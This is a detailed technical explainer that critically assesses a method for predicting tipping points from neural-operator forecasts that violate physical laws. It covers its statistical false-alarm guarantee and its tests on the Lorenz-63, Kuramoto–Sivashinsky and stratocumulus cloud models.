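Even before a tipping point, the network's forecasts violate the law slightly, and by varying amounts. The team therefore needs to know how large the loss normally is. Let F(p) be the probability that an ordinary pre-tipping forecast has a loss of at most p. This function is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of the loss. Nobody knows F exactly, but n calibration forecasts give an estimate:

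F̂(p) = (number of calibration losses that are at most p) / n

In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz showed that this estimate is close to the truth everywhere at once. In its modern form, their inequality says that for n independent samples from the same distribution, the probability that F̂ and F differ by more than ε at any p is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this probability equal to a small number δ and solving for ε gives

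ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, the true curve lies within a band of half-width ε around the estimated one. The lower edge of the band is

L(p) = max{0, F̂(p) − ε}

The user now chooses the false-positive rate α, the highest probability they will tolerate that a forecast of ordinary pre-tipping behaviour sets off the alarm. The threshold l(α) is the smallest loss p at which L reaches 1 − α, or equivalently, at which F̂(p) is at least 1 − α + ε.

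For example, with n = 10,000 and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.0195. If α = 0.07, F̂ has to reach 0.9495, so the threshold is the 9,495th smallest calibration loss. About 5 per cent of the calibration losses lie above it, and the other 2 percentage points of α are a margin for the uncertainty in F̂.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose the true curve lies inside the band, which happens with probability at least 1 − δ. Then F(p) ≥ L(p) at every p, and in particular

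F(l(α)) ≥ L(l(α)) ≥ 1 − α

A new pre-tipping forecast sets off the alarm only if its loss exceeds l(α). This happens with probability 1 − F(l(α)), which is at most α.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues derive the same result slightly differently. The true threshold, F⁻¹(1 − α), is the loss that a fraction α of pre-tipping forecasts exceed, and l(α) is at least as large. Any forecast with a loss above l(α) therefore also exceeds the true threshold, so the probability of an alarm is at most the probability of exceeding the true threshold. In their last step, however, they describe the first probability as "lower bounded" by the second, which would allow a false-positive rate above α. They should have written "upper bounded", and the result still holds because their preceding steps establish that upper bound.

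### Why the team uses the whole distribution

The team presents its threshold as a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use any model's past errors to set limits with a stated error rate. The most common version, split conformal prediction, ranks a new loss against n calibration losses. If all n + 1 losses are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution is the same in any order, the new loss is equally likely to have any rank. With 99 calibration losses, the new loss has a 5 per cent chance of being among the five largest of the 100, so the 95th smallest calibration loss is a threshold for α = 0.05. Barber and Pananjady (2025), in *Predictive inference for time series*, give the general rule, which sets the threshold at the (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) quantile of the calibration losses.

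For α = 0.03, the rank method needs only 33 samples, but its guarantee is weaker. The 3 per cent is an average over all possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a higher rate. To be 99.9 per cent sure that the rate is at most 3 per cent for the set actually drawn, a user could take the largest of 227 losses as the threshold, since 0.97²²⁷ is just under 0.001. The team's band needs about 4,200 samples for the same α and certainty.

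The additional samples make the result hold for every α at once. A user can look at the calibration losses, compare several thresholds and then choose, without weakening the guarantee. The team considers this crucial for risk assessment and policy, where different people may tolerate different rates of false alarms. For someone who needs only one α and can fix it in advance, the band requires more samples than necessary.

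The team also objects that the usual approach relies on exchangeability and needs fresh samples. But their own inequality requires independent samples from one distribution, which is a stronger condition, since exchangeable samples can depend on each other.

### How small can α be?

L cannot exceed 1 − ε, because F̂ is at most 1. If α is smaller than ε, L never reaches 1 − α, so no threshold exists. The smallest usable α is therefore ε, and the threshold is then the largest loss in the calibration set.

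In the Lorenz test, the team set δ = 0.001 and α = ε ≈ 0.03. Solving for n gives ln(2000) / (2 × 0.03²), or about 4,200 samples. Because ε is proportional to 1/√n, an α of 0.01 needs about 38,000 samples, and 0.003 needs about 420,000.

A small α matters because a forecaster checks the alarm repeatedly. The team states that the guarantee holds at all time steps. This is true of each forecast taken separately, but the chance of at least one false alarm grows with the number of forecasts. If each of 30 independent forecasts has a 7 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.93³⁰, or about 89 per cent. Keeping that chance to 5 per cent would require an α of about 0.0017 and about 1.3 million calibration samples for the band.

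These figures are for the highest rate that the guarantee allows. On average, the rate is closer to α − ε, because the threshold includes the margin ε. With α = 0.07 and ε = 0.05, a typical rate is about 2 per cent per forecast, and the chance of at least one false alarm in 30 independent forecasts is 45 per cent. When α equals ε, a new loss has to exceed every calibration loss to raise an alarm, and for independent samples the average chance of this is 1/(n + 1). With 4,200 samples, that is about 0.02 per cent, far below the guaranteed maximum of 3 per cent.

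Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues accept that false alarms are difficult to avoid on a long enough run at any α above the smallest. They recommend the smallest α for suppressing them, and note that it becomes more effective as the calibration set grows, because the largest of many losses is harder to exceed. At this setting, the RNO avoided a false alarm in the control run without a stall.

Calibrating on whole runs would address the problem more directly. A forecaster would record only the largest loss from each pre-tipping run and set the threshold from these maxima. The cloud test used 100 calibration trajectories. With that many exchangeable runs, a new run of the same length would have at most a 1 in 101 chance of exceeding the largest maximum at any time before tipping. The threshold might be higher, but its error rate would apply to the whole monitoring period, which is what someone using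 an alarm usually cares about.

### Missed events and the meaning of an alarm

The guarantee doesn't limit how often the method misses tipping points. An alarm with an infinite threshold would satisfy it for every α but would never go off. All the calibration data come from before tipping, so they contain no information about how large the loss will be afterwards. If G(p) is the probability that a forecast beyond the tipping point has a loss of at most p, the chance of missing the event in one forecast is G(l(α)), and nobody can estimate G without examples of tipping.

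Raising the threshold prevents false alarms but makes missed or late alarms more likely. Lowering α raises the threshold, and so does finding a larger maximum in a bigger calibration set. In the fastest of the team's wing runs, all three networks tended to place the stall too late at the three smallest usable values of α, while larger values gave accurate forecasts.

The team proposes tuning α on trajectories with known tipping events, where these exist, to strike the balance between early detection and false alarms that suits the application. Because the band is uniform, the false-positive guarantee still holds after this tuning. But the method's main attraction is that it needs no data from tipping events, and tuning requires such data. If no one has observed a system tip, the examples would have to come from simulations or other systems, where the network may fail in a different way.

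α is also not the probability that a given alarm is false, which rises as tipping points become rarer. Suppose that a real tipping point lies ahead in 10 of 1,000 forecasts, and the alarm catches all 10. With α = 0.07, up to about 69 of the other 990 forecasts also set it off, so as few as 10 of 79 alarms, or 13 per cent, are real.

### Samples from the same trajectory

The inequality behind the band requires independent samples, but the team's samples cannot all be independent. The team generated 15 Lorenz trajectories, used ten for training and kept five for calibration and testing combined. An α of 0.03 requires about 4,200 samples, so each of these five trajectories must have supplied hundreds. Successive forecasts along one trajectory start from similar states, so their losses are likely to be similar.

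The table gives the smallest α under two extreme assumptions, both with δ = 0.001. The first is that every sample is independent, and the number of samples shown for it is the number the reported α requires. The second is that each trajectory counts as a single sample.

| Test | α used | Samples required | Calibration trajectories | Smallest α if each trajectory counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
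| Lorenz-63 | 0.03 | about 4,200 | at most 5 | 0.87 |
| Kuramoto–Sivashinsky | 0.07 | about 780 | 30 | 0.36 |
| Clouds | 0.07 | about 780 | 100 | 0.19 |

The second assumption is too pessimistic, because distant parts of a trajectory do add information. The effective number of samples lies between the values implied by the two assumptions, and the team did not estimate it.

Research on conformal prediction suggests that dependence is often a manageable problem. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, studied β-mixing processes, in which observations far enough apart are almost independent. They showed that the standard method still works for such processes if their statistics are constant over time, with a small penalty. Translated into false alarms, their bound is

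false-positive rate ≤ α + ε_cal + δ_cal + ε_test

Here ε_cal is the allowed gap between the calibration losses and their true distribution, δ_cal is the probability that the actual gap is larger, and ε_test measures how much the new data still depend on the training data. The first two terms play the same roles as ε and δ in the team's band, but their values have to account for the dependence, which the team's formula for ε does not do.

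The size of the penalty depends on how long the system's memory lasts. Barber and Pananjady simulated a series in which each error is the sum of the latest random disturbance and the t before it. Prediction intervals meant to cover 90 per cent of outcomes covered fewer whenever t was greater than zero, and the shortfall appeared to be proportional to t/n, where n is the number of samples. They then proved a bound of this kind for a broad class of mixing processes. The bound also applies to predictors that use a fixed number of past observations, much as the RNO uses a few true intervals to warm up. An earlier result by Oliveira and colleagues gives a shortfall of order √(t/n). If dependence lasts for 100 of 4,200 samples, t/n is 2.4 per cent, which is tolerable compared with an α of 3 per cent, but √(t/n) is 15 per cent, which is too large.

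Both results assume that the influence of a system's past eventually fades. But before tipping, the Lorenz and Kuramoto–Sivashinsky systems move periodically, and in strictly periodic motion the starting phase determines every later phase. Samples spread over many cycles of one trajectory may still give a good picture of its losses, but they reveal little about how losses vary between trajectories.

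### Conditions that keep drifting

The guarantee assumes that losses on new pre-tipping forecasts have the same distribution as those in the calibration set, but the method is meant for non-stationary systems, where that distribution can change.

The Lorenz test shows how uneven the calibration data can be. Its control parameter follows ρ(t) = 154 + 8e^(t/100), starting at t = −600, and the system tips when ρ reaches about 166, near t = 40. Because the growth is exponential, ρ stays below 155 until t = −208, which is 61 per cent of the pre-tipping period. If the calibration samples are spread evenly over that period, most come from conditions far from the tipping point and few from just before it, when forecasting may be harder for the network.

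An average over the whole period can hide a high rate of false alarms at the end. Suppose that 5 per cent of pre-tipping forecasts come from the last stretch and all of them set off the alarm. If only 2.1 per cent of the earlier forecasts are false alarms, the overall rate is still 7 per cent. Oliveira and colleagues likewise note that the coverage of conformal prediction can be better than promised for easy cases and much worse for hard ones. They also show that separate guarantees for chosen groups of cases can extend to dependent data if the groups are not too rare. In a test where every run ends in tipping, false alarms from the last stretch would also be hard to spot, because they would look like correct forecasts that came slightly early.

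Statisticians have developed several methods for data whose distribution changes, but each is difficult to apply here. One gives more weight to the calibration samples that most resemble the new conditions. According to Barber and Pananjady, this requires knowing how the distribution has shifted, which is seldom possible for a time series. The method also needs some samples that resemble the new conditions. In the simulations, the team can take these from other runs of the same system, right up to the tipping point, but someone monitoring a single system that is warming steadily has no record of the warmer states to come.

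Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès instead adjust the limits at every step according to how well the previous ones performed. This requires almost no assumptions about the data and controls the error rate over a long run, though Oliveira and colleagues note that it gives no guarantee for an individual forecast. It would also be risky for a tipping alarm, because if the loss climbs gradually as the system approaches a tipping point, the threshold would climb with it and could cancel the warning. To prevent this, the forecaster would have to know whether each rise was harmless before adjusting the threshold, but with a lead time of T, they would have to wait T to find out.

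## Does it work when the equations are fully known?

The alarm is easiest to check on a system whose equations and future conditions are known exactly. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues tested it on two such systems, Lorenz-63 and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, using the drifting parameters from Patel and Ott's *Using Machine Learning to Anticipate Tipping Points and Extrapolate to Post-Tipping Dynamics*. In both systems, the motion is periodic at first and turns chaotic once the parameter passes a threshold. Researchers had already used machine learning to predict tipping points in standard systems of this kind (Quanta Magazine, 2022). The new method differs by using violations of a physical law to predict when the change will happen.

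### Lorenz-63, 64 seconds ahead

The Lorenz-63 system describes a fluid heated from below. Its variable x measures how fast the fluid overturns, and y and z describe temperature differences within it.

dx/dt = σ(y − x)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

The parameter ρ represents the strength of the heating. In Patel and Ott's set-up, σ stays at 10 and β at 8/3, while ρ rises at an accelerating rate:

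ρ(t) = 154 + 8e^(t/100)

The tipping point lies near ρ = 166. The formula reaches that value when e^(t/100) = 12/8 = 1.5, so t = 100 ln 1.5, or about 40.5. Time is in the equations' own units, which the team calls seconds. The peaks of z alternate between two heights before the tipping point and vary irregularly after it.

The team's 15 trajectories run from t = −600 to t = 200. Each began from a random state, and the team discarded the first 50 seconds to let the system settle into its periodic motion. They used ten trajectories for training and split the other five between calibration and testing, which left at most four for testing.

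The RNO predicts 0.32 seconds at a time, so a lead time of 64 seconds takes 200 steps, about 17 times the 12 covered in training. To predict the tipping time correctly, it has to raise the alarm near t = −23.5, when ρ is only 160.3. With a false-positive rate α of about 0.03, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues report an error close to zero. If monitoring starts at the beginning of a trajectory, the RNO also has to process about 1,800 intervals before t = −23.5 without a false alarm.

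The data make the task easier because all the trajectories follow the same ρ(t) and differ only in their starting states, so a given value of ρ is always followed by the same later values. Whenever ρ is 160.3, for example, it will be 166 in 64 seconds. A network that can infer ρ from the shape of the orbit can therefore learn the schedule in training, at least up to where the training data end. Patel and Ott set their network a harder task on the same system. They trained it on a single trajectory up to t = 0, when ρ was 162, so it had no examples of the last 40 seconds before tipping.

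The speed of the drift also matters. When Patel and Ott slowed it so that ρ rose only from 165.5 to 165.6 during training, their network missed the tipping point and kept predicting periodic motion. Adding random disturbances to the system fixed this, apparently because they pushed the orbit into nearby states that the network could learn from. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues used one drift rate for each of the two equations.

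### Why the date can be right when the state is wrong

The RNO's predictions of the state are off by 26 per cent after 128 steps, yet the alarm dates the tipping point correctly at 200. This is possible because the physics loss doesn't measure whether the system is in the right place on its orbit. If the true motion is a sine wave and the forecast is the same wave running 4 per cent of a cycle late, the relative L2 error is about 25 per cent. But when the governing law doesn't change with time, a delayed copy of a true solution is also a solution, so its physics loss is zero. When ρ drifts slowly, the loss is small.

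For most of the forecast, the motion is also much easier to predict than chaotic motion, because chaos begins only at the tipping point. A forecast from t = −23.5 to t = 40.5 covers almost entirely periodic motion, in which small errors need not grow exponentially. The time of the tipping point depends on the slow rise of ρ, not on the details of the state. Near the threshold, ρ rises by about 0.12 per second, so a one-second error in that time corresponds to an error of less than 0.1 per cent in the critical value of ρ.

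The transition is a saddle-node bifurcation like the one described in the first section, except that here a stable periodic orbit, rather than a resting state, meets an unstable one and disappears. A network that simply continued the old periodic motion past this point would violate the equations, but only slightly at first. One second past the threshold, a forecast that exactly satisfied the equations for ρ = 166 would violate the second equation by only 0.12x. The team's method still raised its alarm on time, which suggests that the RNO's forecasts deteriorate abruptly near the tipping point. This may be because the network has left the range of its training data, which contain nothing from beyond the tipping point.

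### Checking forecasts against the wrong law

In practice, researchers may know the form of a law but not its exact coefficients. To test this case, Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues added the same fixed amount, η, to σ, ρ and β in the law used for the check, but left the simulated system unchanged. The error in the predicted tipping time stayed below one second at the same 64-second lead time.

Even a perfect forecast now fails to satisfy the shifted equations. Substituting the true solution into them leaves residuals of −η(y − x), −ηx and ηz. With η = 1, for instance, the third is on the order of 100, because z is that large in this range of ρ. But the calibration forecasts contain the same kind of mismatch, so the threshold rises with it. The alarm needs only a further increase in the loss above this background, and the team did observe a bump at the right moment.

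The result also shows that the alarm is less sensitive to errors in the equations than a direct simulation would be. If ρ were 1 higher throughout, it would reach 166 at t = 31.8 instead of 40.5, so someone who simulated the wrong equations could get the tipping time wrong by almost nine seconds, even before allowing for the changes to σ and β. Such errors affect the alarm less because the network learned the system's behaviour from correct data, and the law is used only to judge its forecasts.

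This is good evidence that the method tolerates constant errors in known coefficients. A shift of 1 is 10 per cent of σ and 37 per cent of β, but only about 0.6 per cent of ρ, so the same η tests the three coefficients very unevenly. The test also keeps every term of the equations. If an important process were missing, the mismatch could change as the system drifts, and calibration on earlier data would not correct for that as easily.

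### Kuramoto–Sivashinsky, 16 seconds ahead

The second system is a field u(x, t), with a value at every point x on a loop of length 2π:

∂u/∂t + u ∂u/∂x + ∂²u/∂x² + κ(t) ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ = 0

The second-derivative term amplifies waves and the fourth-derivative term damps them, most strongly at short wavelengths. A small wave with k crests around the loop grows at the rate k² − κk⁴. At κ = 0.08, the rates for k = 1, 2 and 3 are 0.92, 2.72 and 2.52, while the rate for k = 4 is −4.48. The first three waves therefore grow and all shorter ones decay. The remaining term, u ∂u/∂x, transfers energy from the growing waves to the damped ones and keeps the field bounded.

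Before tipping, the solution is a wave pattern that travels around the loop in one direction or the other. It becomes chaotic as κ rises past about 0.08, along the path

κ(t) = 0.0753 + 0.0034e^(t/75.3)

The numbers match less closely than for Lorenz-63. The formula gives κ = 0.08 at t = 24.4, but Patel and Ott saw their simulations turn chaotic near t = 40, when κ is 0.0811. The exact threshold may be slightly above 0.08, since a difference of 1.4 per cent would account for the gap. The system may also take time to change visibly. It becomes chaotic through intermittency, which EPFL, the Swiss federal university in Lausanne, describes as long stretches of almost periodic behaviour interrupted by chaotic phases that become more frequent as conditions change. *Logarithmic periodicities in the bifurcations of type-I intermittent chaos* links the type of intermittency found here to the approach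 of a saddle-node bifurcation.

The gap is as long as the lead time. If the behaviour changes at t = 40, an alarm 16 seconds earlier comes at t = 24, about when κ reaches 0.08. It would come well before the visible change, but perhaps not before the crossing itself.

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues generated 200 trajectories from t = 0 to t = 100, using 160 for training, 30 for calibration and 10 for testing. The 16-second forecast consists of ten 1.6-second steps. The RNO predicted the tipping point accurately at α = 0.07 and came closer to the true time than the MNO at every α shown. Both networks succeeded at lead times of one or two intervals.

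Both networks were checked against the same law and used the same alarm rule, so the difference comes from their forecasts. In forecasts ten steps ahead, the MNO's physics loss fluctuates even before the tipping point, while the RNO's stays low and steady. When the loss fluctuates, no threshold avoids both early and late alarms.

The team describes these lead times as several orders of magnitude longer than the time scales used in training. For this equation, ten steps is only twice the five steps covered in training. The chaos is also weak. Patel and Ott give a growth rate for small errors of about 0.043 per second at κ = 0.0816, so an error doubles in roughly 16 seconds.

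The trajectories are also short. The RNO needs five intervals, or 8 seconds, to warm up, so it can first check at t = 24. If tipping comes near t = 40, even the earliest possible alarm would be only about 16 seconds early. The Lorenz test is much better evidence that the method avoids false alarms because it has a long run-up.

### The check includes the future forcing

In both tests, the physics loss uses the true future value of the drifting parameter. When the RNO predicts from t = −23.5 to t = 40.5, the loss uses ρ = 166, although ρ is still 160.3 when the forecast begins.

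A forecaster who knows the equations and the future values of ρ hardly needs a network, because they can simulate the system or calculate when ρ will reach 166. The tests show that the alarm responds at the right moment under ideal conditions, which is a useful first step, but they don't measure how it performs when the future forcing is uncertain.

A forecaster with no projection of ρ might assume that it will keep its present value for the next 64 seconds. The error in ρ would then be 0.05 for a forecast made at t = −500 and 5.7 for one made at t = −23.5. The test with the wrong law does not cover this case, because adding η moves the whole path of ρ up or down without changing its shape. An error that grows over time can itself raise the physics loss and cause a false alarm. If the calibration data include the larger errors, the threshold rises instead, and the alarm may come late.

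Patel and Ott's network received no values of ρ, past or future, and still predicted that the Lorenz system would turn chaotic. But it predicted the change too late. Its forecasts for t = 60 were still periodic, although the real system had already tipped by then. The physics-loss alarm could use a law that does not contain the uncertain parameter. The first Lorenz equation, dx/dt = σ(y − x), holds however ρ changes, but checking it alone would let many more wrong forecasts pass.

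### Neither change is irreversible

The changes in these two tests are reversible, although Caltech presents the research as a step toward predicting irreversible shifts. Patel and Ott classify both changes as non-hysteretic, so the periodic motion returns if the parameter goes back below its threshold. Both changes are abrupt shifts in the kind of motion, and they meet the paper's loose definition of a tipping point but not the stricter definitions that require a change to be hard to undo.

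The Lorenz system can also tip with hysteresis, at a much lower value of ρ. It starts in a steady state, with the fluid turning over at a constant speed. This state becomes unstable at ρ = 24.74, but a separate chaotic state already exists below that value. Patel and Ott tested this transition with ρ(t) = 22 + 7.5e^(t/100), which passes the critical value at t = −101. The system stayed close to the unstable steady state for more than 100 seconds and then jumped to chaos. Their network, trained on data up to t = 0, kept predicting the steady state after the real system had left it. With random disturbances, it did predict a departure, but its forecasts then grew without bound. Patel and Ott suspect that data from before tipping will usually be enough on its own to predict behaviour afterwards only when there is no hysteresis.

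A physics check might not have caught the first of these failures. For any fixed ρ above 1, the steady state is x = y = ±√(β(ρ − 1)), z = ρ − 1. At ρ = 30 that gives x = y = 8.79 and z = 29. These values make every rate of change in the three equations zero, so the state still satisfies the equations exactly, even though it is unstable and the slightest disturbance will eventually drive the system away. A network that kept predicting this state would have almost no physics loss and would not trigger the alarm. At the two transitions that the team tested, by contrast, the old periodic motion stops being a solution, which the physics loss can detect.

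## Can it forecast the loss of low clouds?

The cloud test concerns a possible change in the real climate, the break-up of the low clouds that shade the subtropical oceans. The alarm also relies on less physics in this test, because Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues checked the network's forecasts against only one of the five equations that produced the data. They report a forecast nearly two and a half years ahead with an error of about ten days.

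### How low clouds cool the Earth, and how CO2 could break them up

Stratocumulus clouds are low clouds with tops typically below 2 km. CliMA's *FAQ* (2019), from a climate-modelling consortium led by Tapio Schneider, describes them as the most common cloud type on Earth. Over the sea they often form nearly unbroken decks covering thousands of square kilometres, especially off California, Peru and Chile, and Namibia and Angola. They cover about 20 per cent of the tropical ocean.

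*The role of small-scale cloud, aerosol, and radiation processes for Earth's climate*, a Caltech doctoral thesis by Singer (2024), describes a typical stratocumulus deck as only about 200 metres thick. The deck still reflects a lot of sunlight, and because its top is low and almost as warm as the sea, it traps little of the heat that the Earth radiates. Stratocumulus clouds therefore cool the planet on balance, by a global average of about 8°C according to Singer. Where a deck breaks up, it leaves scattered cumulus clouds that typically cover 10 to 20 per cent of the sky.

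Convection in a stratocumulus deck starts at the top, whereas most convection starts at a warm surface. The cloud top cools by radiating heat upward, and the chilled air sinks. This drives a circulation that carries moisture up from the sea. Its turbulence also mixes in warm, dry air from above (entrainment), which dries the cloud. The deck lasts as long as moisture from the sea makes up for the drying.

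Carbon dioxide (CO2) weakens this circulation by increasing the heat that the air above the cloud radiates downward. With more CO2 or water vapour in that air, the downward radiation comes from lower, warmer levels, so the cloud top loses less heat overall. In a formula that Singer fitted to detailed simulations, doubling the CO2 raises the effective temperature of the downward radiation by 3.1 × ln 2, or about 2.1°C, and doubling the water vapour raises it by 5.3 × ln 2, or about 3.7°C. Warmer air generally holds more water vapour, so warming adds to the direct effect of CO2.

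If the sinking air no longer reaches the sea surface, the cloud loses its moisture supply. Meteorologists call this decoupling. Singer uses an established measure of how close a deck is to it:

𝒟 = (latent heat flux / cloud-top cooling) × (cloud thickness / height of cloud top)

The latent heat flux is the energy that evaporating water carries up from the sea. More evaporation brings decoupling closer, even though it supplies moisture, because the vapour releases heat when it condenses in the cloud, which makes it harder for cold air to sink through the cloud. The deck decouples when 𝒟 reaches about 1. If the flux is 100 watts per square metre, the cooling is 70, and the cloud fills the top quarter of the layer, 𝒟 is 0.36. If the flux rises to 150, the cooling falls to 40, and the cloud fills a third of the layer, 𝒟 is 1.25.

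Two feedbacks can turn a gradual weakening of the cloud deck into an abrupt loss. As the cloud cover shrinks, the total cooling at the cloud top falls, which raises 𝒟 further. More sunlight also reaches the sea, which warms and evaporates more water. Both effects persist after the deck has gone, so lowering CO2 slightly does not bring the clouds back.

### The 2019 simulations

Global climate models cannot simulate this process directly because their grid cells are about 100 km wide, while the relevant turbulence occurs at a scale of about 10 metres. In *Possible climate transitions from breakup of stratocumulus decks under greenhouse warming*, Schneider, Kaul and Pressel (2019) instead used large-eddy simulation for one representative patch of subtropical ocean. This method computes the larger turbulent motions explicitly. They linked the patch to a column of tropical atmosphere, so that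 extra sunlight absorbed where the cloud had thinned could warm the tropics and, in turn, the air above the cloud deck.

The cloud deck broke up when CO2 rose above 1,200 parts per million (ppm). The loss of the clouds added about 8°C of warming globally and 10°C in the subtropics, on top of the warming from the CO2 itself. The deck returned only after CO2 had dropped far below 1,200 ppm. Schneider calls 1,200 ppm a rough estimate in Caltech's announcement of the study, *High CO2 Levels Can Destabilize Marine Layer Clouds*.

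Tan, Schneider and colleagues had already found in *Large-eddy simulation of subtropical cloud-topped boundary layers* (2017) that stratocumulus decks break up in sufficiently warm climates, also because cooling at the cloud top weakens.

### A cloud deck in five equations

Large-eddy simulations take too much computation to produce hundreds of long training runs, so the forecasting team used a much simpler model by Clare Singer and Tapio Schneider. It describes one column of air and the sea beneath it with five equations.

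| Quantity | What its equation represents | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of the cloud-topped layer | Conservation of mass | Air mixing in from above, air sinking from above |
| Energy of the air | Conservation of energy | Heat from the sea, warm air from above, cloud-top cooling, export to other regions |
| Total water in the air | Conservation of water | Evaporation, dry air from above, export to other regions |
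| Cloud fraction | Adjustment to a level set by 𝒟 | Coupling or decoupling of the cloud and the sea |
| Sea surface temperature | Energy budget of the sea surface | Sunlight, infrared radiation, evaporation, direct heat transfer, heat uptake by the ocean |

The first three equations express conservation laws, though they contain approximate formulas for several processes. The fourth is an empirical rule. It moves the cloud fraction toward

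target = 100% − 80% / (1 + e^(−8(𝒟 − 1)) / 9)

This gives a target cloud cover of 96 per cent at 𝒟 = 0.35, 60 per cent at 0.73 and 28 per cent at 1, so most of the loss occurs within a narrow range of 𝒟, even before the feedbacks act.

To find the tipping point, Singer raised CO2 in steps and let the model settle after each one. The deck survived at 1,200 ppm and broke up at 1,300. In a separate sensitivity test, the threshold was 1,350 ppm. When Singer lowered CO2 again, the deck did not return until CO2 fell to 400 ppm.

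In the forecasting runs, CO2 rises continuously:

CO2(t) = 400 × 1.1^t + 2.5 W(t)

Here t is the time in years, and W is a random walk that adds small fluctuations. CO2 starts at 400 ppm and grows by 10 per cent a year. It reaches 1,300 ppm after 12.4 years, 1,350 after 12.8 and almost 2,700 at the end of the 20-year run. The deck should therefore break up in about the thirteenth year, or slightly later if it takes time to respond.

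### The forecast and its error

Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues generated 150 of these runs, using 45 for training, 100 for calibration and five for testing. The lead time of 2.45 years equals seven of the network's 128-day intervals.

For the main test, the physics loss was the difference between the two sides of the first equation, which describes the depth of the layer. In a single test run with a false-positive rate α of 0.07, the predicted tipping point was 0.03 years, or about 11 days, from the true one.

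The team also checked the forecasts against all five equations. They scaled each equation's error by the size of its quantity, because the quantities differ by several orders of magnitude. The forecast error was again 0.03 years, this time at α = 0.08. Leaving out four equations therefore seems to have made the alarm only slightly less accurate, if at all, although the slightly different values of α make the comparison inexact.

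The choice of α also matters little. The RNO's error is very low for most values tested, is close to zero at α = 0.08, and hardly grows as α rises within a reasonable range. The physics loss must therefore rise so steeply near the tipping point that it crosses a range of thresholds at almost the same time.

The RNO gave better warnings than the MNO and the RNN at most values of α, even though it predicted the state only slightly better. On the same model, rising variance and autocorrelation were not reliable warnings.

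### What the mass check assumes

The equation behind the main test is

dz/dt = w_e − Dz + w_v

The depth of the layer is z. Entrainment deepens it at the rate w_e, and sinking air makes it shallower at the rate Dz. The last term, w_v, is ventilation, the extra mixing that occurs when cumulus clouds push through the top of the layer.

Conservation of mass alone does not determine how much air mixes in. The check calculates w_e and w_v using the model's own formulas. For entrainment, the formula divides the cloud-top cooling by a measure of how much more buoyant the air above the cloud is. The cooling in turn depends on cloud fraction, CO2 and water vapour. Ventilation depends on cloud fraction:

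w_v = 1.69 mm/s × (100% − cloud fraction) / 80%

w_v is zero when the cloud deck is complete and 1.69 mm/s, or 146 metres a day, when the cloud fraction falls to its minimum of 20 per cent. A forecast with the wrong cloud cover will therefore usually violate the equation, unless other errors cancel the difference. This helps explain how an equation for the depth of the layer can be used to detect the loss of its clouds.

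The true runs satisfy the check almost exactly because the same formulas generated the data, but real clouds may not follow those formulas. Salazar and Tziperman, in *Exploring Subtropical Stratocumulus Multiple Equilibria Using a Mixed-Layer Model*, describe the same kind of deck with a different entrainment formula, which includes the effect of drizzle. Their equation has no ventilation term, and they set entrainment to a constant once the cloud decouples. Someone monitoring a real deck would have to choose between such formulas or measure the mixing.

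As in the Lorenz test, calibration could compensate for a constant error in the chosen formula, but an error that grows as the cloud deck thins could still cause a false or late alarm. The cloud test is good evidence that one accurate equation can be enough, but much weaker evidence of what conservation of mass can do without accurate formulas for mixing.

### How impressive is an error of 11 days?

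All the runs follow the same CO2 formula and differ in their random fluctuations. After 12.4 years, the random part has a standard deviation of 2.5 × √12.4, or 8.8 ppm, and CO2 is rising by about 124 ppm a year. If the cloud deck always breaks up at the same CO2 level, the tipping dates should therefore have a standard deviation of only about 26 days.

Someone who ignored the clouds and guessed the average tipping date for every run would then be within 11 days about a third of the time. The network does not receive the date and does not work this way, but the comparison shows that a single 11-day error is weak evidence of precision. The absence of an early alarm is more informative, because the method had to avoid a false alarm for about eight years if monitoring began as soon as the network had warmed up.

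The fluctuations also limit how precise a forecast can be. Over 2.45 years they typically add or subtract 3.9 ppm, which shifts the tipping date by about 11 days. A forecaster who did not know the future fluctuations could not do much better than that on average. The physics check takes CO2 levels as an input, so this limit may not fully apply to it.

### Why 2.45 years does not mean 40

CO2 grows far faster in the model than in the real atmosphere. It rises by 26 per cent within the lead time, since 1.1^2.45 = 1.26. Real CO2, at a little above 420 ppm, has recently grown by roughly 2.5 ppm a year, or about 0.6 per cent. At that percentage rate, a 26 per cent rise takes about 39 years. If growth instead stays at 2.5 ppm a year, a 26 per cent rise to a threshold of 1,300 ppm takes about 108 years.

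The method has not been shown to warn of real cloud loss four decades ahead. Even if CO2 grows more slowly, clouds still respond within days. If the network kept its 128-day interval, it would have to make more than 110 predictions in a row instead of seven, and its error in the state is already 8.5 per cent after 16. To make only seven predictions, it would need intervals of more than five years each. The team found that the exact interval mattered little, but only for intervals on the order of 100 days.

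The drift would also be harder to detect at the real rate, because CO2 would rise by only 0.2 per cent during each interval, compared with about 3.4 per cent in the test. Random fluctuations would matter more as well. Over 40 years, those in the team's formula would typically add up to about 16 ppm, or about two years of growth with CO2 near 1,300 ppm and rising by 0.6 per cent a year. Scaling the 11-day error in proportion to the lead time would give about six months.

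The model's ocean is only 1 metre deep, so its temperature adjusts in about 50 days. Liu-Schiaffini and colleagues call this depth arbitrary because it affects how fast the model reaches equilibrium but not the equilibrium itself. The depth can still affect when the model tips. For a more typical mixed layer of 30 metres, Singer gives an adjustment time of about four years. If CO2 grew by 10 per cent a year, it would rise by 46 per cent in that time, so the ocean's temperature would lag far behind and the cloud deck would probably last longer.

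The shallow ocean partly makes up for the fast CO2 growth. In the test, CO2 rises by 1.3 per cent in the time the sea takes to adjust. With a 30-metre layer and growth of 0.6 per cent a year, it would rise by 2.4 per cent. In both cases sea temperature nearly keeps up with the CO2, so the test imitates that aspect of slow warming reasonably well. It does not reproduce the decades of weather and natural variability that a real forecast would have to cover.

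### Would real cloud decks tip?

The method can forecast a tipping point in the Singer–Schneider model whether or not one exists in nature. Its usefulness for real clouds depends on the evidence that they have such a tipping point.

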